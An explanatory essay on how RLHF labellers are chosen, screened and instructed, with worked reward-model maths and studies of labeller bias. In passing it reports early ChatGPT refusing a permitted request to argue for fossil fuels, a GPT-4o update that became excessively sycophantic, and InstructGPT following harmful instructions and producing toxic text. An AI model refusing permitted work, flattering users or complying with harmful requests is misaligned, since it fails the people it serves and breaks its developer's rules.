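# Disclosing who labels RLHF data and what they are told

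## How human feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people rated or ranked higher than the alternatives. A developer pays or recruits these people, called labellers, to write, compare or rate model answers, usually under written instructions, and turns their judgements into a training signal. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of 2022.

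Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as only one part of "post-training", the stages that follow a model's initial training on web text. Developers now devote much of their post-training effort to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. No program can check whether a country should admit more immigrants, so on questions like that the training signal still has to come from human judgement or from a model that imitates it.

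### From raw text to ranked answers

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing "instead of turning left, she turned ___", and notes that the model picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning this way, along with biases in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then a string of loosely related facts and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

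Developers start with demonstrations, which are sample answers to sample prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on these with the same next-word objective as before, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. The classic example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a vendor (a company that recruits and manages labellers for developers). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from these contractors.

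A demonstration gives the model one answer to imitate, while a comparison also gives it information about which answers to avoid. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers from best to worst. A full ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the records of which answer ranked higher in each pair are called preference data.

### The reward model and the training objective

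Labellers cannot score every answer that a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model to predict what they would say. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives as the standard one:

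P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y))

Here x and y are two answers to the same prompt, r(x) and r(y) are their scores, and P is the probability that a labeller picks x. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for x gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point, which they did by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

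The developer fits the scores by minimising a loss over the preference data:

Loss = −E[log σ(r(x) − r(y))]

In each pair, x is now the answer the labeller chose and y is the other answer. E is the average over all pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, and 2.3 if it gave that answer a 10% chance. Minimising the loss therefore moves the predicted win probabilities towards the rates at which people chose each answer, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.

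Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The letter π stands for the model in training, and π₀ for a frozen copy of the model made after supervised fine-tuning. E[r(x)] is now the average score of the answers that π generates. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average, over answers that π generates, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)), where π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer x. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards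 kinds of text that no labeller judged, where the reward model's scores mean little.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning stage. It writes the reward in terms of the ratio π(x)/π₀(x), substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

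Developers usually repeat these stages. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating preference data, safety policies and reward models, and some of the ratings may be AI feedback, which comes from a model instead of a person. Anything a developer discloses about labelling therefore describes a changing process at one point in time.

### One contested prompt, from instruction to behaviour

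In February 2023 OpenAI published part of the guidelines it gave its "reviewers", its word for labellers. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported for Fortune that the document was dated July 2022 and had a section on "culture war" topics. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT could give a user "an argument for using more fossil fuels". It was not to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, though it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

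Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for the argument for fossil fuels. The ratings behind its answer are not public, so the numbers here are invented. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refuses this request nine times in ten. Labellers then compare two answers, one that makes the argument and one that declines on environmental grounds. They might well split if they went by their own views, but with the guideline to follow, they should mostly rank the argument higher. If they do so 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores the argument about two points above the refusal.

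The training objective determines how much that lead changes the model's behaviour. At the objective's optimum, the odds between any two answers are their starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. The odds of arguing rather than refusing start at 1 to 9, so the model complies 10% of the time. With β at 1, the odds rise to about 0.8 to 1 and the model complies 45% of the time; with β at 0.5, it complies 86% of the time. If the guideline had told labellers to prefer the refusal, and they had followed it equally well, compliance at β = 1 would have dropped to about 1.5%, so one line of instruction can move the model in either direction. The effect also extends to prompts that no labeller saw, because models generalise from the labellers' ratings. OpenAI relies on this generalisation because it cannot write a rule for every input.

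In practice, however, ChatGPT refused this request from December 2022 because it went against "promoting sustainability", Fox News reported in *Tucker Carlson*. Labellers may have misapplied the rule, the reward model may have learned to reward refusals from other prompts about harm, or a later change may have overridden the guideline (Kopytoff notes that OpenAI updated the document that same December). OpenAI conceded that fine-tuning sometimes falls short of its intent, but readers could not tell from the published text which of these had happened. Such gaps have also appeared in later models. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, against the company's published rules.

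An instruction to labellers can also affect a model more than intended. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward epistemic humility. They suspect that labellers therefore favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers ran no experiment to confirm their explanation, but this is a rare case of a developer attributing a model's manner to a specific labelling instruction.

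### Encoded values

A model's encoded values are its stable tendencies on contested matters, such as what it refuses, how it hedges and which side it favours. The term does not imply that a model holds values as a person does. Because the tendencies must be stable, one strange answer to an oddly worded prompt does not count as an encoded value.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how the stances a model expresses change during training. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to small open models at many points during training, drew five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Most of the change came early, from training on demonstrations. On immigration, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability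 of a neutral answer by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supporting answer by 0.15.

Preference training on UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, then had a smaller effect. With PPO, support rose by 0.11 on immigration and by 0.20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, which seems fair for immigration but slightly understates the change on climate. They attribute the small changes to standard datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers usually take much the same stance, so comparing them teaches the model little about stance. When they built pairs with contrasting stances, preference training reshaped the models' positions, and the result varied with the algorithm.

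The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on public data. A developer whose guidelines address political topics may well collect more contrasting pairs. Still, a disclosure about labelling that described the comparisons but left out the demonstrations could miss the larger influence.

### Where human choices enter

The outcome of training with human feedback depends on who judges the model's responses, what the developer tells them, which prompts they see, and how the developer combines their judgements. InstructGPT is old, but Ouyang and colleagues were unusually frank about all four in describing it.

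The labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how far they agreed with the researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and they said that they were therefore aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labellers'. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore prefer one of two responses during training and the other during evaluation. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, note that researchers influence feedback through their guidelines even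 when they rate nothing themselves. OpenAI (2024) intended its first Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, partly as guidance for labellers.

The choice of prompts gets less attention. Most of InstructGPT's comparison prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, and for most of the project those customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees. Over 96% of the data was in English. Only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% for a moral judgement. If the 1.1% share held across the whole set, whatever the reward model learned directly about moral questions came from a few hundred prompts.

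Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one person, so disagreement on a given prompt usually went unrecorded. The loss function combines conflicting preferences across prompts, which is in effect an implicit voting rule. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average labeller's preference was always the right target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

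### The disclosure question

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers often say reward models are central to performance, but that very few descriptions exist of how these models are trained or evaluated. They called for more transparency, which could mean disclosing different amounts of information to different audiences. These options differ considerably in usefulness and in the burden they place on developers.

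Published material is available to everyone, including competitors and people looking for ways around the rules. A developer can also disclose it to a narrower audience. A regulator can receive files in confidence, and may have the legal power to demand them and to penalise false statements. An auditor checks the files against the developer's claims and can report a conclusion without releasing them. Researchers need data detailed enough to reanalyse, but can publish their findings without the underlying records.

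OpenAI's 2023 post touched on most of these. The company published part of its guidelines and said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers and exploring third-party audits. It also invited researchers to apply for subsidised access to its models, which is not the same as access to the labelling records. The post did not mention regulators. Any reader could see the rule for the fossil-fuel prompt in the published guidelines, but only someone with the ratings could have checked whether labellers followed it.

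## Who is hired to label, and how far background changes the ratings

Developers and vendors decide whom to recruit, how to test them and whom to keep mostly for reasons of quality and cost, but on contested questions these choices can also change which opinions enter the data. The size of this effect depends on how much people's backgrounds and habits affect their ratings, which researchers have measured on several large datasets.

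### Marketplaces and vendors

A developer can post labelling work on an open marketplace and choose among the people who take it up. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) pays workers for each small task, while Upwork lets clients hire freelancers by the hour. A developer can also use a vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on steering large language models with feedback and found that almost all used people from such sources for training, evaluation or both. In at least 13 of the papers, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing seed examples or judging outputs.

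InstructGPT's labelling team had about 40 people. OpenAI's labelling projects can now include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some of them rate ChatGPT's answers in real users' conversations, and others review the raters' work. A developer can hardly know that many labellers personally, so more depends on the vendor's recruitment and checks.

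### Screening for agreement

Candidates for the InstructGPT labeling team took a four-part test. First, they marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning that the text could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance by being sexual, violent, judgemental or political. Ouyang and colleagues compared these marks with their own. Second, candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings. Third, candidates wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

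The cut-offs were soft: 75% agreement on both the sensitivity marks and the rankings, and a grade of 6 for the written replies. The question about cultural groups was a substitute for something the researchers could not do. They wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content in many areas, but for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic criteria. They therefore relied on what candidates said about themselves, worked from anonymised results and made the final choice subjectively. (A voluntary survey of the labellers recorded some of the team's demographics.)

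A test of this kind favours people who already judge as the developer does, and a small difference in outlook can greatly affect who passes. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the candidates share the researchers' view of political speech and agree with them on 80% of items, while the other half see it differently and agree on 70%. With 100 test items and a strict cut-off of 75%, about 91% of the like-minded candidates would pass, but only 16% of the others. The resulting team would be 85% like-minded. A soft cut-off would have a weaker effect in the same direction.

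Careless people also disagree with researchers, and a developer has good reason to exclude them. But an agreement score does not distinguish a careless reader from a careful one with different views. This hardly matters when the question is whether a text contains graphic violence, because most people can see that. It matters more when the question is whether a text is "judgemental", because careful readers can disagree.

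Academic researchers have used similar filters. For *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), the researchers opened a qualifying round to MTurk workers in five English-speaking countries who had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of 97%. One researcher rated 17 items as a stand-in for "ground truth". Workers qualified only if they stayed within one point of that researcher's ratings and seldom disagreed strongly with the other workers. Fifty-six people qualified. Previous clients' judgments also affected who could take part, because they determined the acceptance rates.

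Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their screened team had unusual tastes. They hired a separate group from the same vendors without giving them the test, and these people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened team. Members of the unscreened group agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team. The researchers also divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

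This is decent evidence that others shared the team's general idea of a good answer. It is much weaker evidence about contested questions. InstructGPT's answers were so much better than GPT-3's that people with very different politics could easily agree on which was better, and very few of the prompts asked for a moral judgement. The researchers called for more work on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

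### A few people, most of the data

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic invited US-based MTurk workers with the platform's "master" qualification to talk to a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers then closely reviewed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They assessed how sophisticated and varied each worker's conversations were, but not which replies the worker preferred, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge replies well. Workers who did well joined a select list for the rest of the project. The researchers later hired Upwork freelancers too, and vetted them lightly.

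Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with their labellers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. OpenAI's soft cut-off of 75% would have excluded many people at that level, although the two companies used different test items. Anthropic's approach therefore probably let in more error and more opinions that differed from the researchers' own, but the 63% figure does not show how much of each.

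The researchers had tried MTurk's general and international workers and found the quality of their data considerably lower, so they kept to the United States. The evidence for this decision, which fixed the nationality of most of the pool, was rather weak, because they relied on spot checks and did no systematic study.

When a few people do most of the labelling, each has a lot of influence on the reward model, because the usual loss function gives every comparison the same weight. At the early stage when the researchers were deciding whom to assess, the 20 or so prolific labellers had contributed about 80% of the data, or about 4% each on average. The pool changed afterwards, but if they kept up that share to the end, each judged around 6,500 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons in the full dataset.

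A headcount can hide how unevenly the work is divided. If 20 of 100 labellers did 80% of the work in equal shares and the other 80 split the rest equally, the effective pool would be about 31 people by one standard measure of concentration, which divides 1 by the sum of everyone's squared share. The mix of views in a small group also depends heavily on chance. If one eligible worker in ten held a certain minority view, a random group of 20 would include nobody with that view about 12% of the time.

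Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of labelers small because this made it easier to communicate closely with people doing the task full-time. But with a smaller team, it matters more whether labelers' backgrounds affect their ratings.

### How much ratings differ between groups

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgements and other responses from 1,484 people, whom the recruitment platform Prolific selected to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers chose 1,500 comments, favouring borderline ones because they expected background to matter most there.

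After allowing for differences between comments, Black participants gave ratings that were on average 0.29 points higher than White participants, and Hispanic participants gave ratings 0.30 points lower than White participants. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Ratings did not differ detectably between men and women or between education levels. Even in a reading-comprehension task where the passage settled the answer, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people with a high-school education on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answer.

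These gaps are modest, and the evidence for them is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The regression had a term for each comment but not for each participant. Each participant rated about 50 comments, so one unusually strict participant counted as about 50 separate observations about their group.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average scores with the comments' existing scores from an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants, so they inferred that the original labellers were more likely to have been White. That inference is not very secure, because noise alone would lower the correlations for Black and Asian participants. Each comment received about nine ratings, which in a sample that mirrors the US population means roughly one from a Black participant and often none from an Asian participant.

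Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, used a model that includes a term for each labeller. They searched major conferences for datasets of safety ratings that recorded labellers' demographics and their country of birth, residence or nationality. The search returned 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets met the criteria. They sorted labellers into cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasis on survival to emphasis on self-expression.

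Their starting model for ratings on a scale was:

rating = β₀ + u + v + ε

Here β₀ is the overall average, u is how strict this labeller generally is, v is how unsafe this item generally seems, and ε is whatever remains. The researchers then added demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity), cultural zone, or both, and measured how much the variance of u fell. A 5% reduction means background accounts for 5% of the lasting differences in strictness between labellers.

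| Dataset | What people judged | Labellers | Demographics alone | Cultural zone alone | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| PRISM | Safety of their own chatbot conversations | about 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% | none |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 4.4% (n.s.) | 18.4% | 18.5% |
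| D3 | Offensive text | about 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | about 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% (n.s.) | 1.1% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | about 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5% (n.s.) | 1.7% (n.s.) | 2.1% (n.s.) |

The percentages are reductions in the variance of u, and "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

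Of these, DICES-990 and PRISM are the closest to what RLHF labellers see. DICES-990 is well suited to comparing labellers because about 52 people in the United States and India judged each of its 990 conversations. In PRISM, people from many countries rated their own conversations, so each item had only one rater. This makes it hard to tell whether a rater was strict or just raised more difficult subjects.

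Across the eight datasets, demographics explained an average of 5.3% of the differences in strictness, and cultural zone explained 5.1%. In six of the eight, cultural zone still improved the predictions after the researchers controlled for demographics. However, the average for cultural zone falls to 3.2% without CulturalFrames. People from each culture rated a different set of images in that dataset, so what look like differences between cultures may be differences between images.

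Background therefore leaves most of the variation in strictness unexplained. But strictness is an overall average, so opposite differences between groups can cancel out. If one group were harsher than another about insults to religion but more lenient about sexual content, the model could show little effect of background.

Saakyan and colleagues also compared groups item by item. They divided the cultural map into four quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if labellers from exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. Starting from a uniform prior, they used the votes to calculate the probability that most labellers in a quadrant would find the item unsafe. One comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight labellers from secular, self-expressive countries marked it as harmful, while all five from traditional, self-expressive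 countries did. The resulting probabilities are 0.2% and 98.4%, so most labellers in one of these quadrants would almost certainly disagree with most in the other.

By this test, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive in DICES-990, DIVE, D3 and CREHate, compared with 3.0% in Severity, which was only two of 66 items. Some of the larger figures probably reflect chance, because the researchers required only three votes from a quadrant. Two "unsafe" votes out of three give a probability of 69%, which can be enough for an item to count. When the researchers raised the threshold for the whole pattern from 50% to 70%, the overall rate fell to about 3%. In their conclusion, they describe the 10% as the share of unsafe items that a narrow pool would miss, but in their results it is the share of all items with usable votes from at least two quadrants.

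Even the lower figure could matter for a model used worldwide. At that rate, a pool of labelers with nobody from one cultural region would probably call about one item in 30 safe when most people from that region would not.

### From group averages to individuals

A difference between group averages may be a very poor guide to any one labeller's ratings, and inferring a person's judgement from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. In POPQUORN, Black participants rated comments 0.29 points more offensive on average than White participants did. If ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point within each group, a randomly chosen Black participant would find it more offensive than a randomly chosen White participant about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. If the groups were also the same size, race would account for about 2% of the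 variance in ratings.

The same gap can still affect a model, because adding labellers tends to cancel out individual quirks but not a difference that a whole group shares. If the share of Black labellers rose from 10% to 50% and the share of White labellers fell by the same amount, the average rating would rise by about 0.12 points, whatever the size of the pool. That would change how comments near the cutoff are classified.

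In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues trained models to predict how individual people would label toxic comments, adding layers for groups defined by one attribute at a time, such as an age band. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) report in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that these layers brought no improvement over a model without demographics or one with randomly shuffled groups. Orlikowski and colleagues concluded that such attributes could not explain how people labelled.

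Zhang and Çöltekin came to a different conclusion on the same toxicity data by combining many attributes, including education, political ideology, age, race, income and the importance of religion. They scored models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed toxic labels and false alarms. The better of their models without demographics scored 0.543, and their best model with demographics scored 0.645. On a hate-speech dataset, the score rose from 0.608 to 0.725.

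This probably overstates what demographics contribute. The better model without demographics had to learn a separate output for each labeller, often from 20 or fewer labels, so it was not a strong baseline. The researchers also split the training and test data by text rather than by person, so at least 2,262 of the 2,316 people in the hate-speech data appear in both parts. Seven attributes together can nearly identify an individual, so the model with demographics may have learned the habits of particular people more than those of groups.

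In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) avoided this problem in their main hate-speech dataset by testing only on people whose labels the model had never seen. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, given here in percent. For the models they fine-tuned on this dataset, adding demographics changed AUC by −0.1 to +0.6 points. The gains on POPQUORN were mostly larger and reached 7.5 points for one small model. When they described the labeller to an off-the-shelf language model instead, its predictions got worse in five cases out of six.

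They also looked at when demographics help. Gains were greatest when labellers mostly agreed in the training data but often disagreed in the test data. In the best of four set-ups, real demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while randomly shuffled ones gave 64.5. In the other three, the gain was 0.2 points or less. Demographics therefore do improve predictions in some cases, and the 2023 conclusion was too sweeping, but knowing someone's background still does little to help a model predict their ratings. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's own rating behaviour or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did.

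A demographic table for a labeller pool would give an outsider a rough idea of which way the pool's average might lean, but would not show how its members judged. The table might also contain errors. Saakyan and colleagues point out that people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most on a labelling platform.

When people disagree on a question, the label can also depend on who happens to receive the task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to choose between two courses of action in each of 2,262 dilemmas about matters such as empathy and assertiveness. All ten agreed on some dilemmas and split about evenly on others. If each question had only one judgement, as in most of InstructGPT's data, chance would decide which side of an even split the model learned from.

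Finished models show little of this division. The researchers put the dilemmas to 25 models, told them to commit to one option and collected 20 answers to each dilemma from each model. Even where people were evenly split, a model chose the same action in more than 90% of its answers on average. This test cannot show which stage of training made the answers so uniform.

### Labellers who contradict themselves

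All of these comparisons assume that a rating expresses an opinion the person would give again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption often fails, and that developers should check it before working on how to combine ratings. They cite decades of survey research which found that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

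In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

Such contradictions were fairly common. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, and the same person's ratings of a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. The paper reports a higher overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 36%, but that figure includes four pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so people who rated them differently could just as well have been paying attention.

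The more consistent half of the labellers also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. As a share of the rating scale, that difference is nearly twice the gap between Black and White participants in POPQUORN, although the tasks differed. Removing the highly inconsistent labellers flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

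Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent people were, though the researchers could not rule out small effects. To find inconsistent people, a developer would have to look at the ratings themselves, for instance by including a few repeated questions.

A developer that drops inconsistent labellers to improve quality might therefore end up with a stricter pool, and perhaps a model that refuses more. It is unclear whether the stricter ratings would be more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias towards permissive ratings among people without stable views. But the scale may produce part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The researchers also leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

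### Ratings made by AI or at random

Some ratings come from AI rather than the labeller. Cox reported on 22 September 2026 that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One of them said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Two of the contractors he interviewed worked for Mercor, which told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

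Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Cox spoke to four unnamed contractors and obtained internal documents. His reporting establishes that these things happen, but not how often.

Vendors also have trouble detecting AI use. According to an internal document, contractors who review others' work should not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work. Wording and punctuation can reveal AI use in written feedback, but not when a labeler only chooses between two answers.

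The effect on a model depends on what replaces the honest judgement. In the earlier fossil-fuel example, an 88% preference for the answer that made the argument gave it a lead of about two points. If one judgement in five were random, the observed preference would drop to about 80% and the lead to 1.4 points. With β at 1, the model would then comply with the request 31% of the time instead of 45%. The preference would also drop to about 80% if just one labeller in ten deliberately picked the worse answer every time.

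Random choices blur the labellers' preference, but a chatbot's choices could replace it with the chatbot's own consistent preference. If many labellers consulted the same chatbot, hiring more of them would not average out its preference. The chatbot's choices might also pass the usual checks, because a chatbot can follow written instructions closely and give similar answers to similar questions. A demographic survey of the labellers would not reveal the problem either, since it would describe the people who submitted the ratings, not the chatbot that made them.

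## What labelling instructions decide

Labelling instructions are the guidelines, worked examples and rulings on hard cases that developers use to explain to labellers what makes one answer better than another. Detailed instructions can lead labellers with different opinions to give nearly the same ratings, while vague ones make the ratings depend more on who is labelling.

### Definitions, examples and trade-offs in InstructGPT

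Ouyang and colleagues printed part of the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, in which labellers had to check that the finished models' answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. By OpenAI's definitions, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful one contains accurate information and does not mislead. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment, or "institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing".

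A definition like this involves value judgements. By counting environmental damage as harm, OpenAI gave labellers a reason to mark down some answers they might otherwise have accepted. But it did not list the institutions necessary to human wellbeing, so each labeller had to decide whether, say, a central bank or a police force was one.

Examples made the definitions more concrete. Labellers learned that "the president" does not necessarily mean the US president, and that an answer should not claim that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. If a user asked why Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise instead of saying it was "not totally clear".

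Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so OpenAI told labellers how to weigh them. Labellers were usually to rank the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. The exception was when the other answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside "high stakes" areas such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labellers were to rank the one more likely to harm the end user lower, or mark a tie if the task did not make clear which one that was.

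This rule still leaves a lot to the labeller. Suppose a user wants a short speech against a local wind farm. One answer is lively but exaggerates how many birds the turbines kill, and the other is accurate but too full of caveats to deliver. The labeller has to decide whether the lively speech is "much" more helpful and whether the exaggeration is "slight", and a supporter of wind power may well judge the exaggeration more severely than an opponent. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labellers to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and ultimately to use their "best judgment".

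OpenAI also changed its instructions during the project. At first, labellers marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected class or contained sexual or violent content. Narrower questions leave less to the labeller's judgement, but they require the developer to decide in advance which harms count.

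The researchers amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent, but at least one error remained. For rating toxic text, labellers had separate instructions to score how plausibly an answer continued a sentence, from 1 (not at all plausible) to 7 (excellent). In a later example, a plausible continuation scores 2, which fits only the 0-to-2 scale that OpenAI mentioned at the start. A labeller who noticed would have had to guess or ask in the project's chat room. Answers given there could affect the data as much as the written instructions, so published guidelines would be incomplete without them.

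### Helpfulness first in training, harmlessness first in evaluation

The printed trade-off rule is from InstructGPT's final evaluation, for which the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were what they "really care about". Labellers had put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, so a reader who took the printed rule for the training rule would get the priorities backwards.

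OpenAI had practical reasons for the difference. A model that put harmlessness first would have to refuse some requests, and it might overgeneralise and refuse innocent ones too. Customers also needed different limits. Toxic text from a public chatbot is harmful, but a developer can use it to train a toxicity filter.

InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when this could lead to harm, which Ouyang and colleagues considered perhaps its greatest limitation. When they prompted it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. One would expect these results from a model whose labellers put helpfulness first, but they do not prove that the labelling instruction caused them. Demonstrations also teach a model to comply, and the researchers did not report training a second model on ratings made under the evaluation rule.

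"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that InstructGPT hedges partly because labellers were told to reward epistemic humility. This is plausible, because a labeller who cannot tell whether an answer is correct can still see that it sounds modest. But for evaluation, OpenAI gave labellers nearly the opposite advice about a question about Hillary Clinton, where an uncertain reply counted as misleading.

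To test the explanation, researchers could collect ratings of the same answers under instructions with and without the line about humility, train a reward model on each set of ratings, and compare the resulting language models. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the model trained on it.

### One standard or many views

A developer can use instructions to suppress labellers' own views or to collect them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. Under prescriptive instructions, labellers apply one standard whether or not they agree with it. Under descriptive instructions, they give their own opinions, as they would in a survey.

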